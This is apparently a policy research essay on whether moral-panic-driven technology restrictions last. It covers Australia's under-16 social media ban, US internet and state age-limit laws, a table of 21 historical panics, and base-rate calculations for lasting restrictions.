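Constitutional law explains most of the difference between the United States and Germany, and why the American bans that lasted were the older ones. Judges saw pinball and early arcade games as machines, so towns could ban them as they might ban a noisy workshop. Once games had characters and plots, they alarmed parents more, but they also looked more like films, and the courts protected them.

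The difference between South Korea and China has more to do with whether players and companies could get a rule repealed. In South Korea, they could lobby elected politicians, and games were one of the country's main cultural exports. Chinese companies are far less able to object because they cannot sell a game without a government licence. Regulators issued no new licences between July 2021 and April 2022, while companies were implementing the three-hour limit.

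## Will the new limits on social media last?

Since December 2025 Australia has required social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, and several other countries have adopted age limits. These limits are too new for the 20-year test, but the results of the internet laws the United States passed in the 1990s are already clear. There is also a year of evidence from Australia on whether an age limit keeps children off the platforms.

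### The first internet laws

In June 1995 Senator James Exon showed his colleagues a binder of pornographic pictures from the internet, and the Senate backed his proposed ban by 84 votes to 16. Weeks later *Time* ran a cover story on "cyberporn" that relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate. He had calculated that 83.5% of the images in certain online discussion groups were pornographic. Critics soon pointed out that those groups made up a tiny part of the internet.

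Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, as part of the same law that introduced the V-chip. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" material online to anyone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it.

Exon had borrowed the indecency standard from broadcasting, but in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court refused to treat the internet like radio. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the internet, unlike radio, was not limited by scarce frequencies and that users seldom came across sexual material by accident. Most websites also had no practical way to check a visitor's age, so the ban would have silenced much speech between adults. Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law on commercial websites, but the courts blocked it before it took effect, and the government's last appeal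 failed in 2009.

One part of the 1996 act, Section 230, survived. Two congressmen wrote it as an alternative to Exon's approach, and it protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The cyberporn alarm therefore led to a legal protection that social media companies still use.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 lasted too. It requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC enforces it, and Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle a case over children's data on YouTube.

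The privacy law gave companies a much weaker First Amendment argument than the bans on content did, because it restricted what they did with data rather than what anyone could say or read. It was also easy to obey. A site for a general audience has to comply only if it knows that a user is under 13, so Facebook and its rivals set 13 as their minimum age and took users' word for their age. In a 2011 survey led by the researcher danah boyd, 55% of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and about three-quarters of those parents had helped to create it. The privacy law easily passes the 20-year test as an enforced law, but the minimum age that grew out of it kept few children out.

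Congress did secure one lasting limit on online content by making it a condition of federal funding. A 2000 law required schools and libraries to filter out obscene images if they wanted federal help paying for internet access, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2003. In 2006, when parents were worried about sexual predators on the social network MySpace, the House voted 410–15 for a bill that would have made schools and libraries with the same subsidies block social networks and chat rooms for minors. Librarians objected that the bill would also cover many harmless sites, and the Senate never voted on it. In 2008 MySpace and Facebook promised nearly all the state attorneys general that they would improve safety. MySpace then lost most of its users to Facebook, and age limits received little attention for more than a decade.

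### Haidt and his critics

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, revived concern about social media's effect on teenagers with *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He first points out that smartphones and apps such as Instagram spread among teenagers between 2010 and 2015, when adolescent depression was rising steeply. In American government surveys, the share of teenage girls who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Haidt blames lost sleep, less time with friends, broken concentration and addiction, and thinks girls suffer most on social media because they compare themselves with others.

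Haidt argues that a child who quits social media while their friends stay loses touch with them, so few children leave, even if many would be happier with nobody on it. He therefore wants a minimum age of 16 for everyone.

The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that researchers had looked for large effects and found small and mixed ones, and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this analysis combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They put the correlation between heavy social media use and poor mental health among girls at roughly 0.2, which would account for about 4% of the variation.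 Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small associations overall.

Correlations cannot show the direction of influence, so the better evidence comes from controlled and natural experiments. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in 2018, and the users' well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 54th.

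In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, the sceptic in the dispute over violent games, pooled 27 experiments on social media and got almost the same number, 0.088, which he concluded could not be told apart from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed experiments lasting a day with others lasting weeks, and that people who stop using social media for a day may just be feeling withdrawal. As with violent games, the two sides disagree less about the numbers than about what they mean. Most of these studies also recruited students or adults, so they provide little evidence about 12-year-olds.

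None of the experiments tests the trap that Haidt describes, because the volunteers' friends all stayed online. A national age limit could test it if most children left.

### Australia's under-16 law

In 2024, the wife of Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, read Haidt's book and told her husband to do something. He drew up a plan for his state, and the national government soon adopted the idea. Australia's parliament passed the law on 29 November 2024, eight days after receiving the bill. A journal editorial, *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), cites a government-commissioned study in which 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media and about 70% of the users had seen harmful content. Those figures don't show how much a ban would improve children's mental health.

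Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, or risk a fine, originally A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has concentrated on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube (*Social Media Minimum Age Compliance update*, 2026). The law restricts only accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in.

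### Did children leave?

Social Media Today reported that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first three months. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reported that Meta later put its own first-year total at 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts. Surveys of children are a better guide than these totals, because a child may have several accounts, abandon one or open another after losing it.

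The regulator surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the results:

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
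| Had a parent who was unaware of their social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had one afterwards. The survey had no comparison group in another country. The children were also a few months older in the second round, which would normally mean more accounts and could hide some of the law's effect. Some may have hidden an account once they knew that the law forbade platforms to give them one, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

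Most of the children who kept accounts did not need to trick the platforms. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The regulator blames the platforms. It has an interest in doing so because it wrote the guidance they were supposed to follow, but the children's answers support its view.

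Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the law's effect in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, published in the *BMJ*. They followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be nearly alike except that the law covers only the younger one, so a jump in use at the 16th birthday would suggest the law was working. They found no clear jump, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

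That comparison had very little power to detect an effect. The estimate for daily use was based on 87 adolescents close to the cut-off, and its margin of error ran from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83. The researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of 45 points, far more than anyone should expect from a new law in three months. The raw figures may show a smaller effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. With only about 100 people in the older group, some of that difference is probably due to chance.

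A third survey took place in July 2026, seven months after the law began. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes the results, which appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. They reported about as much daily use as a different group had in February 2024. A mass departure from social media would have shown up in this comparison, but a modest change could easily have gone undetected because the survey was small and the two groups were different people questioned more than two years apart.

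All three surveys therefore point to a small fall in accounts and a smaller fall in use. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026), a review for Tech Policy Press, makes the result look even worse by reporting that more than 80% of under-16s went on using social media accounts. In the regulator's survey, that was the share who used the platforms in any way, and only half as many had their own account.

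The surveys can't settle the argument between Haidt and his critics, because too few children have left social media to show what happens when a whole year group goes without it. But a smaller share of children now think that everyone their age uses it, which is the first change Haidt would hope to see.

### The government's response

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, conceded in June 2026 that the ban was too easy to avoid, according to South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026). iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reported that his government still defended the law, comparing it to minimum drinking ages, which teenagers also break but few people want to abolish.

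The government also asked for stronger powers through a bill to double the maximum fine and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*. By October the maximum was A$109.2 million and the regulator was gathering evidence for the Federal Court, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The minister responsible said the commissioner was preparing a case, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, expected it to name Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Days later Meta faced a class action over alleged harm to Australian children, as de Guzman (2026) reported in *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*.

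Australia's age limit also faces constitutional challenges. The country has no general right to free speech, but its High Court has long held that the constitution implies a freedom of political communication. The court heard challenges to the law, including one from Reddit, in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). A government lawyer described the law as a modest and justified curb on political expression. Australian courts ask whether a burden on political communication is proportionate to a legitimate aim, an easier standard for a government to meet than strict scrutiny.

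### How many countries have followed?

Counts of countries with age limits vary with what they include. In July 2026 the news agency AFP listed more than 20 countries with proposals or laws, five of them with restrictions in force (Hürriyet Daily News, *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*). In September Ayobami (2026), in *Countries move to ban social media for children*, counted seven with measures in place or on the way. In October Perrino, who defined interest more loosely, found that more than 60 countries were exploring restrictions and seven had implemented them.

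| Position in October 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Passed or implemented a national age restriction | Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, Vietnam |
| Postponed after passing | Malaysia, until January 2027 |
| Proposed an alternative to a full ban | Canada, European Union |
| Ruled out or opposed a full ban | Estonia, Mexico, South Africa |

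Perrino's list of eleven covers very different rules. Brazil lets under-16s keep their accounts if they link them to a guardian's, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026). Indonesia's limit covers the gaming platform Roblox as well as YouTube and TikTok. The British government announced its under-16 ban only in June 2026. France is not on the list, although its National Assembly had backed a ban for under-15s and parliament had scheduled another vote for July.

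Companies in Malaysia stalled a law without going to court. The government had told platforms with at least 8 million users to check ages against government identity documents from June 2026, with fines of up to 10 million ringgit, or about $2.5 million. Perrino recounts that companies declined to comply, reportedly because they did not want to handle so many identity documents, and the government quietly postponed the rule until January 2027. The fine was too small to be much of a threat to them. Australia's maximum fine is about thirty times as large, and its law does not depend on one method of checking age.

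The European Union's plan, the KIDS Act proposed by the European Commission, could affect more countries than any other. It would bar under-13s from social media, restrict which services under-15s can use and make companies design their products more safely. It would also override the separate limits that France, Spain, Denmark and Greece have been preparing. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on it. If they do, repeal would need a new agreement among the same institutions, which can take a long time, as with the union's rules on modified crops. An EU-wide law would also be weaker than some governments want, since several prefer a minimum age of 15 or 16.

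Public support gives politicians good reason to act before the science is settled. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a study of teenagers in Bradford, England, cites a 2024 survey in which 72% of British adults supported a ban for under-16s. The study predicts that policymakers will act before the evidence is conclusive, much as Orben's cycle would suggest.

### American states and the First Amendment

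The only national minimum age for social media in the United States grew out of the 1998 privacy law. Starting in 2023, several states passed their own laws, mostly requiring platforms to check ages and get a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued over many of them.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, won most of its early cases against the state laws. Federal judges permanently blocked Arkansas's law in March 2025 and Ohio's in April, relying partly on *Brown*, the 2011 decision that protected violent video games. Appeals courts then began to side with the states. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on accounts for children under 14. California instead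 restricted "addictive feeds", the streams of posts that a platform selects by tracking a user's behaviour. An appeals court allowed most of that law to stand in September 2025.

The Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* encouraged the states. Texas requires a website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the requirement by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the state may keep such material from children and that checking ages burdens adults only incidentally. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny, as it had to the failed 1998 law on commercial websites.

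*Paxton* removed one of the main obstacles in *Reno*, since courts no longer assume that checking a visitor's age is impractical or too great a burden on adults. But it helps the case for social media limits less than their supporters hope, because the Texas law restricted material that children have no right to see, while most Instagram posts are lawful for a 15-year-old to read. *Brown* still protects minors' right to ordinary speech, so a ban on accounts remains much harder to defend than an age check on a pornographic site.

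### Juries and Congress

Lawsuits for damages also put pressure on the companies. Section 230 blocks most claims over what users post, so lawyers for injured teenagers sued over design features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It awarded her $6 million in total. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of children on its platforms.

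Sheila Watters had lost a similar argument about Dungeons & Dragons, but these jurors saw internal company documents about young users, and TSR, the game's publisher, had no comparable documents. The sums are small for Meta, whose daily revenue exceeds $375 million. Thousands of similar claims were waiting, however, and a general settlement could require the companies to change their products. A verdict alone doesn't impose restrictions, and appeals courts may still decide that the design of a feed is protected speech or is covered by Section 230.

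In Congress, the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended, partly because Republican leaders feared censorship. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Bills with large majorities have failed before, including one that passed by 410 votes to 15 in 2006. Another bill, the Kids Off Social Media Act, would ban accounts for under-13s and stop platforms from using personal data to recommend posts to anyone under 17. Of these proposals, the limits on using children's data look most likely to survive in court, because they most resemble the privacy law that has already lasted.

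### Enforced or dormant?

Outside the United States, the new age limits will probably remain law. Australia's law has no expiry date, and 68% of parents in the regulator's survey supported it at least somewhat, both before it began and three months later. An independent review must take place within two years of its start, but reviewers who find that children still have accounts are more likely to recommend stricter checks than repeal. The main threat to the law is that the High Court could strike it down.

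The best precedent for repeal is South Korea's night-time gaming curfew, which did not cover phones and was later dropped. But Australia's government can apply its law to a new service without going back to Parliament, because the law defines a social media platform by what it does. Some children have already begun moving to other services. The share using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, rose from 17% to 22%. A stronger reason for repeal would be a burden on adults. Age checks on everyone could become unpopular if a company leaked identity documents, and voters who supported a rule for children might not accept one that inconvenienced them.

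Enforcement is much less certain. No platform had paid a fine under the Australian law by June 2026. If that continues, Australia's minimum age of 16 could end up like America's minimum of 13, a rule in the terms of service that children get around by entering a false birthday. This could become more likely as public attention moves to newer worries, such as children's use of AI chatbots.

But Australia's law is less likely than Canada's crime comics law to go completely unenforced. Unlike Canada in the 1950s, Australia has a regulator that oversees these companies, with investigators and the power to demand their records. There are only a few large platforms, and they already know a great deal about their users' ages. Age checks can also work when companies apply them. Barnes and colleagues cite research in which visits to pornographic sites fell by 30% to 50% after Britain required checks,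 though some of the missing visitors had switched to VPNs.

The Federal Court case will be a better guide to whether the limits last than another survey. Parliament left "reasonable steps" undefined, and platforms have so far been able to argue that asking for a birthday and checking some users' faces is enough. If a judge disagreed and imposed a fine near the maximum, every platform would have a reason to check the accounts it has ignored. Most children could go on ignoring the law, despite its popularity, if the court ruled for the companies.

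## How often has a panic left a lasting restriction?

Of 21 technology panics old enough to judge, 14 left a binding rule or an industry code that was still in force 20 years after the alarm peaked. Only three left a law that officials still enforced regularly and that limited what adults could do.

### The record

Each row of the table pairs a technology with a country and gives the strongest restriction that followed the alarm. The table leaves out rules that came before the alarm, such as American radio licensing, and rules aimed at something else, such as Britain's obscenity laws.

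| Technology and country | Peak of alarm | Strongest restriction | Outcome after 20 years | Years in force | Enforced? | Whom it limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, Austria | 1790s | Ban on lending libraries | Repealed | 12 (1799–1811) | Unclear | Everyone |
| Novels, Britain | About 1800 | None | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Crime papers and dime novels, US | 1880s | State bans | Law, enforcement unclear | About 60 in New York | At times | Everyone |
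| Penny dreadfuls, Britain | 1895 | None | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Film, Britain | 1910s | Council licences | Enforced law | 117 (since 1909) | Yes | Everyone |
| Film, US | 1934 | State censor boards, Production Code | Enforced law and industry code | Code 34 (1934–1968), last state board closed in 1981 | Yes | Everyone |
| Radio thrillers, US | 1935 | Voluntary codes | Nothing binding | – | – | – |
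| Pinball, US | 1942 | City bans | Law, enforcement unclear | 34 in New York (1942–1976) | At first | Everyone |
| Comics, Canada | 1949 | Crime-comics offence | Dormant law | 69 (1949–2018) | Hardly ever | Everyone, on paper |
| Comics, France | 1949 | Review commission, bans on sales to minors | Enforced law | 77 (since 1949) | Yes | Mainly children |
| Comics, US | 1954 | Comics Code | Industry code | 56 (1954–2011) | Yes, by wholesalers | Everyone |
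| Comics, Britain | 1955 | Harmful Publications Act | Almost dormant law | 71 (since 1955) | Hardly ever | Everyone, on paper |
| Television, US | 1970s | Cap on advertising to children | Enforced law | 36 (since 1990) | Yes | Children's programmes |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1976 | NIH Guidelines | Funding condition | 50 (since 1976) | Yes | Researchers |
| Dungeons & Dragons, US | 1985 | Scattered school bans | Nothing | – | – | – |
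| Video games, US | 1993 | Industry ratings | Industry code | 32 (since 1994) | Mostly, on consoles | Mainly children |
| Internet, US | 1995 | Children's privacy law | Enforced law | 28 (since 1998) | Yes | Children |
| Modified crops, EU | 1999 | Approval, tracing and labelling | Enforced law | 25 (since 2001) | Yes | Farmers and seed companies |
| Modified crops, US | About 2000 | No new limit on growing | Nothing | – | – | – |
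| Game consoles, China | 2000 | Sales ban | Repealed | 15 (2000–2015) | Partly | Everyone |
| Video games, Germany | 2002 | Binding age ratings | Enforced law | 23 (since 2003) | Yes | Children |
| Online games, South Korea | 2010 | Night-time curfew | Not counted, repealed early | 10 (2011–2021) | Yes, with gaps | Children |
| Loot boxes, Belgium | 2018 | Gambling law | Undecided | 8 (since 2018) | Against a few publishers | Everyone |
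| Loot boxes, Netherlands | 2018 | Fine under gambling law | Not counted, cancelled in 2022 | – | – | – |
| Online games, China | 2021 | Three hours a week | Undecided | 7 (since 2019, stricter since 2021) | Partly | Children |
| Social media, Australia | 2024 | Minimum age of 16 | Undecided | Under 1 | No fines by June 2026 | Children |
| Social media, US | 2024 | State age limits | Undecided | Up to 3 | Courts have blocked some | Mainly children |

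The base rates below use only alarms that peaked by 2006, because a rule must reach its twentieth year to pass the test but can fail sooner. Counting recent rules that have already failed, but not recent ones still in force, would make the rate artificially low. The cutoff therefore excludes South Korea's curfew, even though it has already ended.

Several of the older rows involve judgement. American television counts only if its alarm peaked in the 1970s. If the peak was 1954, the only limit in place 20 years later was the broadcasters' voluntary code. The pinball bans and the laws on crime papers covered only some cities and states. If these three rows count as failures, the total drops from 14 to 11. Attributing Britain's obscenity laws to the alarm over novels, and the American ban on indecent broadcasting to the alarm over radio, would raise it to 16. Depending on these choices, the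 rate ranges from 52% to 76%.

It can also be hard to say whether a law is dormant. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Obscene Publications*, still lists the 1955 comics Act among the offences they can charge. The CBLDF, an American group that defends comics in court, calls the Act "largely ignored", and the rarity of prosecutions supports that.

### Three base rates

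| What counts as a lasting restriction | Panics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any binding rule or industry code in force after 20 years | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| A law that officials regularly enforced after 20 years | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| A rule that still reduced adults' access after 20 years | 7 of 21 | 33% |

The first count includes the dormant comics laws of Canada and Britain. Without them it falls to 12 of 21, or 57%.

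The second count consists of film in both countries, French comics, American television, the American internet, European crops and German video games. It leaves out the NIH Guidelines because they are a condition of funding, though the NIH does enforce them. It also leaves out the laws on pinball and crime papers because there is little evidence of how regularly police applied them two decades later. Adding all three would bring the count to 10 of 21, or 48%.

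The third count has the same total but mostly different rows: film in both countries, American crime papers, pinball, American comics, recombinant DNA and European crops. The Comics Code belongs here because, as Nyberg explains, a comic could carry the seal only if it suited the youngest readers, which left adults with the same comics as children. Only film in the United States, film in Britain and modified crops in Europe appear in both the second and third counts. Counting only those rows gives a stricter base rate of 3 in 21, or 14%.

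Since the mid-1950s, no panic over a medium in the table has left a lasting nationwide limit on adults. The closest is console makers' refusal to accept games rated Adults Only. The newer rules that did limit adults concern biotechnology.

A forecaster also needs to know how often rules survive once adopted. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper on the alarm over AI, summarises Cohen's model as one in which official interventions often outlast the panic. The table fits that pattern. Sixteen of the 21 panics led to a binding rule, and in 14 of those cases a rule was still in force after 20 years. The exceptions, Austria's library ban and China's console ban, left nothing behind. But these figures overstate how well individual laws survive, because each row records the rule that fared best. American courts struck down the 1996 ban on indecent material online and every state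 ban on selling violent games to children, but the table records the privacy law and the industry ratings instead.

### How much can 21 cases show?

Suppose there were only eight cases and four of them qualified. The obvious estimate for the next case is 4/8. A standard correction for small samples, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, is the rule of succession. It adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases:

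(4 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 5/10

The rule assumes at the outset that every underlying rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the sample. The estimate doesn't change if the sample is evenly split, but with no successes in eight cases it would be 1/10 rather than zero. That is sensible, because eight failures don't prove that success is impossible.

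The same assumption gives a range for the underlying rate. A rate of 50% would produce four successes in eight cases fairly often, while a rate of 10% almost never would, so the calculation gives much more weight to 50%. The middle 90% of the weight lies between roughly 25% and 75%. Eight cases are therefore too few to distinguish a rate of one-third from a rate of two-thirds.

Twenty-one cases do better, but not by much:

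- For any binding rule or code, the estimate is 15/23, or 65%, with a 90% interval of about 48% to 80%.
- For a regularly enforced law, it is 8/23, or 35%, with an interval of about 20% to 52%. The figures for a limit on adults are the same.
- For an enforced law that limits adults, it is 4/23, or 17%, with an interval of about 6% to 32%.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the rows are independent. Comics account for four of the 14 successes, but the four countries were reacting to many of the same American stories and the same psychiatrist. Governments and industries also learned from one another, as comics publishers did from Hollywood. Statisticians call this Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them had borrowed their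 customs from one another.

One rough correction is to count each technology once and divide that count equally between countries. Genetically modified crops then count as half a success, because Europe restricted them and the United States did not. The 21 rows become 12 technologies with a total of about 7.7 successes, or 64%. The estimate barely moves, but the interval widens to about 40% to 81%. This correction still doesn't account for the 11 of 21 rows that come from the United States and share its constitution and courts.

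### Which panics are missing?

Further calculation can't correct for how the cases were selected. Historians write about panics that left something behind, such as the one over comics, or that now look absurd, such as the one over Dungeons & Dragons. They may never have written about an alarm that produced a few angry editorials but no law. Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about feared technologies, has run articles on the "forgotten" wars on the Walkman and on beepers, the pocket pagers that worried parents, schools and lawmakers before mobile phones did. If the table is missing ten alarms that left no lasting restriction, the broadest base rate falls to 14 in 31, or 45%. It would take 35 missing alarms to lower it to 25%.

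The Pessimists Archive website can't supply the missing denominator, because a collection of fears about technologies that turned out well can't show how often such fears are wrong. The website's stated purpose is to educate people about "technophobia and moral panics", and its supporters say they are defending technological progress. Jason Feifer, who made a podcast with the website's founder, Louis Anslow, wrote in The Washington Post that they had studied fears about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted" (Feifer, 2018). A technology that people abandoned because it was dangerous, such as the hydrogen airship, would not fit that description. According to Pessimists Archive, the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng have both cited the collection in arguing that the alarm over AI is overblown.

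The site shows even less about how often panics lead to law, because a fear that later looks foolish can still leave a restriction. For example, its entry *Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Bill introduced in UK* covers a British comics law that has not been repealed, and mentions a similar one in India. The *Techno-Optimism Archive* (2026), a dataset of old press promises that technology would solve social problems, has a similar limitation because its compilers chose examples of hype.

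Scholars looking for regulation can bias a sample the other way. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies provoke "wonder, then fear, then legislation", and that legislators should usually leave them to general laws on matters such as fraud and injury. A main example is the printing press, which led the Catholic Church to publish its Index of Prohibited Books and the English Crown to license printers. Adding these serious restrictions to the table would raise the share of panics that left a lasting restriction. But Dickinson also quotes a Brooklyn newspaper that warned in 1899 of a "brain-rot contagion" from magazines, and no general law against magazines followed. A third of the panics in the table likewise left no lasting rule.

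### When an alarm becomes safety regulation

Well-founded alarms are also missing, because once everyone accepts that a danger is real, people stop calling the reaction a panic and call the result safety regulation. Ng lists electricity and elevators among beneficial inventions that once caused alarm. Most rich countries now have binding safety codes for both, and hardly anyone thinks of those codes as the legacy of a panic. The table has few technologies that can physically injure people. Adding ten more that governments still regulate for adults would raise the third base rate from 7 in 21 to 17 in 31, or 55%.

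Lists of supposed false alarms can include many cases that were never shown to be false. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 cases that writers had presented as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases qualified: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In others, including the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, regulators had never acted.

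Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of this study used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". That is a good reason to distrust the figure of four, but it does not affect the finding that some of these alarms never led to regulation, which anyone can check without settling the science. Neither the study nor the objection covers how long the regulations lasted, so the 88 cases cannot be added to the table without that information.

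### Maas's list of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has assembled a much wider collection. Maas describes it as a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology. It includes ratings, which Maas calls subjective, of how strong the restraint was and how well the case applies to advanced AI. Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), written for the legal website Verfassungsblog, gives examples ranging from Japan's 250-year restriction of firearms to Edward Teller's unrealized plans for a ten-gigaton bomb.

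Another list, about six times as long as the table, contains only candidates for restraint. To compute a base rate from it, someone would also have to list the technologies that people considered holding back and then built anyway. The entry on nuclear weapons does include a total, with states undertaking or considering between 31 and 38 programmes and abandoning most of them. But governments made those decisions for strategic and diplomatic reasons as well as out of fear, so this rate is weak evidence about the effects of public alarm.

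Many of the other cases involved no alarm either. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network, and officials' conflicts of interest put an end to French hovertrains. Some cases may not involve restraint at all. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time are a simpler explanation.

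Maas's list does include projects that governments dropped before anyone outside had heard of them, whereas every technology in the table had reached the public or was already in use in laboratories. Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens, because an unbuilt technology leaves few records and observers assume it would never have worked. This is plausible, though the same lack of records makes it hard to check. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is a smaller collection of the same kind. Researchers can use both to show that restraint is possible despite strong incentives to go ahead, and to look for the conditions that allowed it, but not to estimate how often it happens.

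## What separates the panics that left restrictions from those that did not?

The two groups differ mainly in whether the panic led to a binding rule. Of the seven panics that left no lasting restriction, five never produced a binding rule: those over British novels, penny dreadfuls, American radio thrillers, Dungeons & Dragons and genetically modified crops in the United States. The other two each produced a rule that did not last long. A factor can help a rule get adopted without helping to keep it in force, so it makes sense to test the two effects separately.

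### Cascades and trigger events

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain how an alarm can build up enough pressure to change the law. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. A striking event brings a danger to mind. People who know little about it take other people's worry as evidence (an informational cascade), while others have doubts but keep quiet or join in to avoid disapproval (a reputational cascade). Each new expression of concern makes the danger easier to recall, so the next person is more likely to believe in it.

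Kuran and Sunstein call campaigners who try to start and steer such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". These campaigners resemble Cohen's moral entrepreneurs, but they can work anywhere, including in government and business. Kuran and Sunstein don't think people who join a cascade are necessarily irrational, since others often do know more than they do. They also accept that a cascade can do good by forcing debate about a neglected problem.

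Canada's law on crime comics is the best evidence that a trigger event matters. The justice minister had refused to propose a law, but Parliament passed one after two young comics readers shot a driver, even though the evidence of harm was no better than before. Members who found the law excessive may have kept quiet to avoid seeming to defend the comics, which would fit a reputational cascade.

The Coombes murder of 1895 led to an official call for action against penny dreadfuls, but the British Parliament did nothing. The campaign against Dungeons & Dragons cited several deaths and reached a national television audience, but no lasting law followed. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, came under lasting rules even though it had not caused a single accident.

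Kuran and Sunstein allow for local cascades, which stay within one region or group, and the fear of Dungeons & Dragons may have been one. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They stress values more than information and argue that risk regulation also endorses one side's cultural vision. On their view, parents who didn't share the campaigners' religious outlook had less reason to see the game as a threat, however many cases they heard about.

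### Evidence of harm

Good evidence seems to have done little to get rules adopted. The quality of evidence mattered most in *Brown*, where California's weak studies helped lead the US Supreme Court to strike down the state's ban on selling violent games to children. German legislators had much the same research but made age ratings binding, because no German court required them to prove harm to the standard applied in *Brown*.

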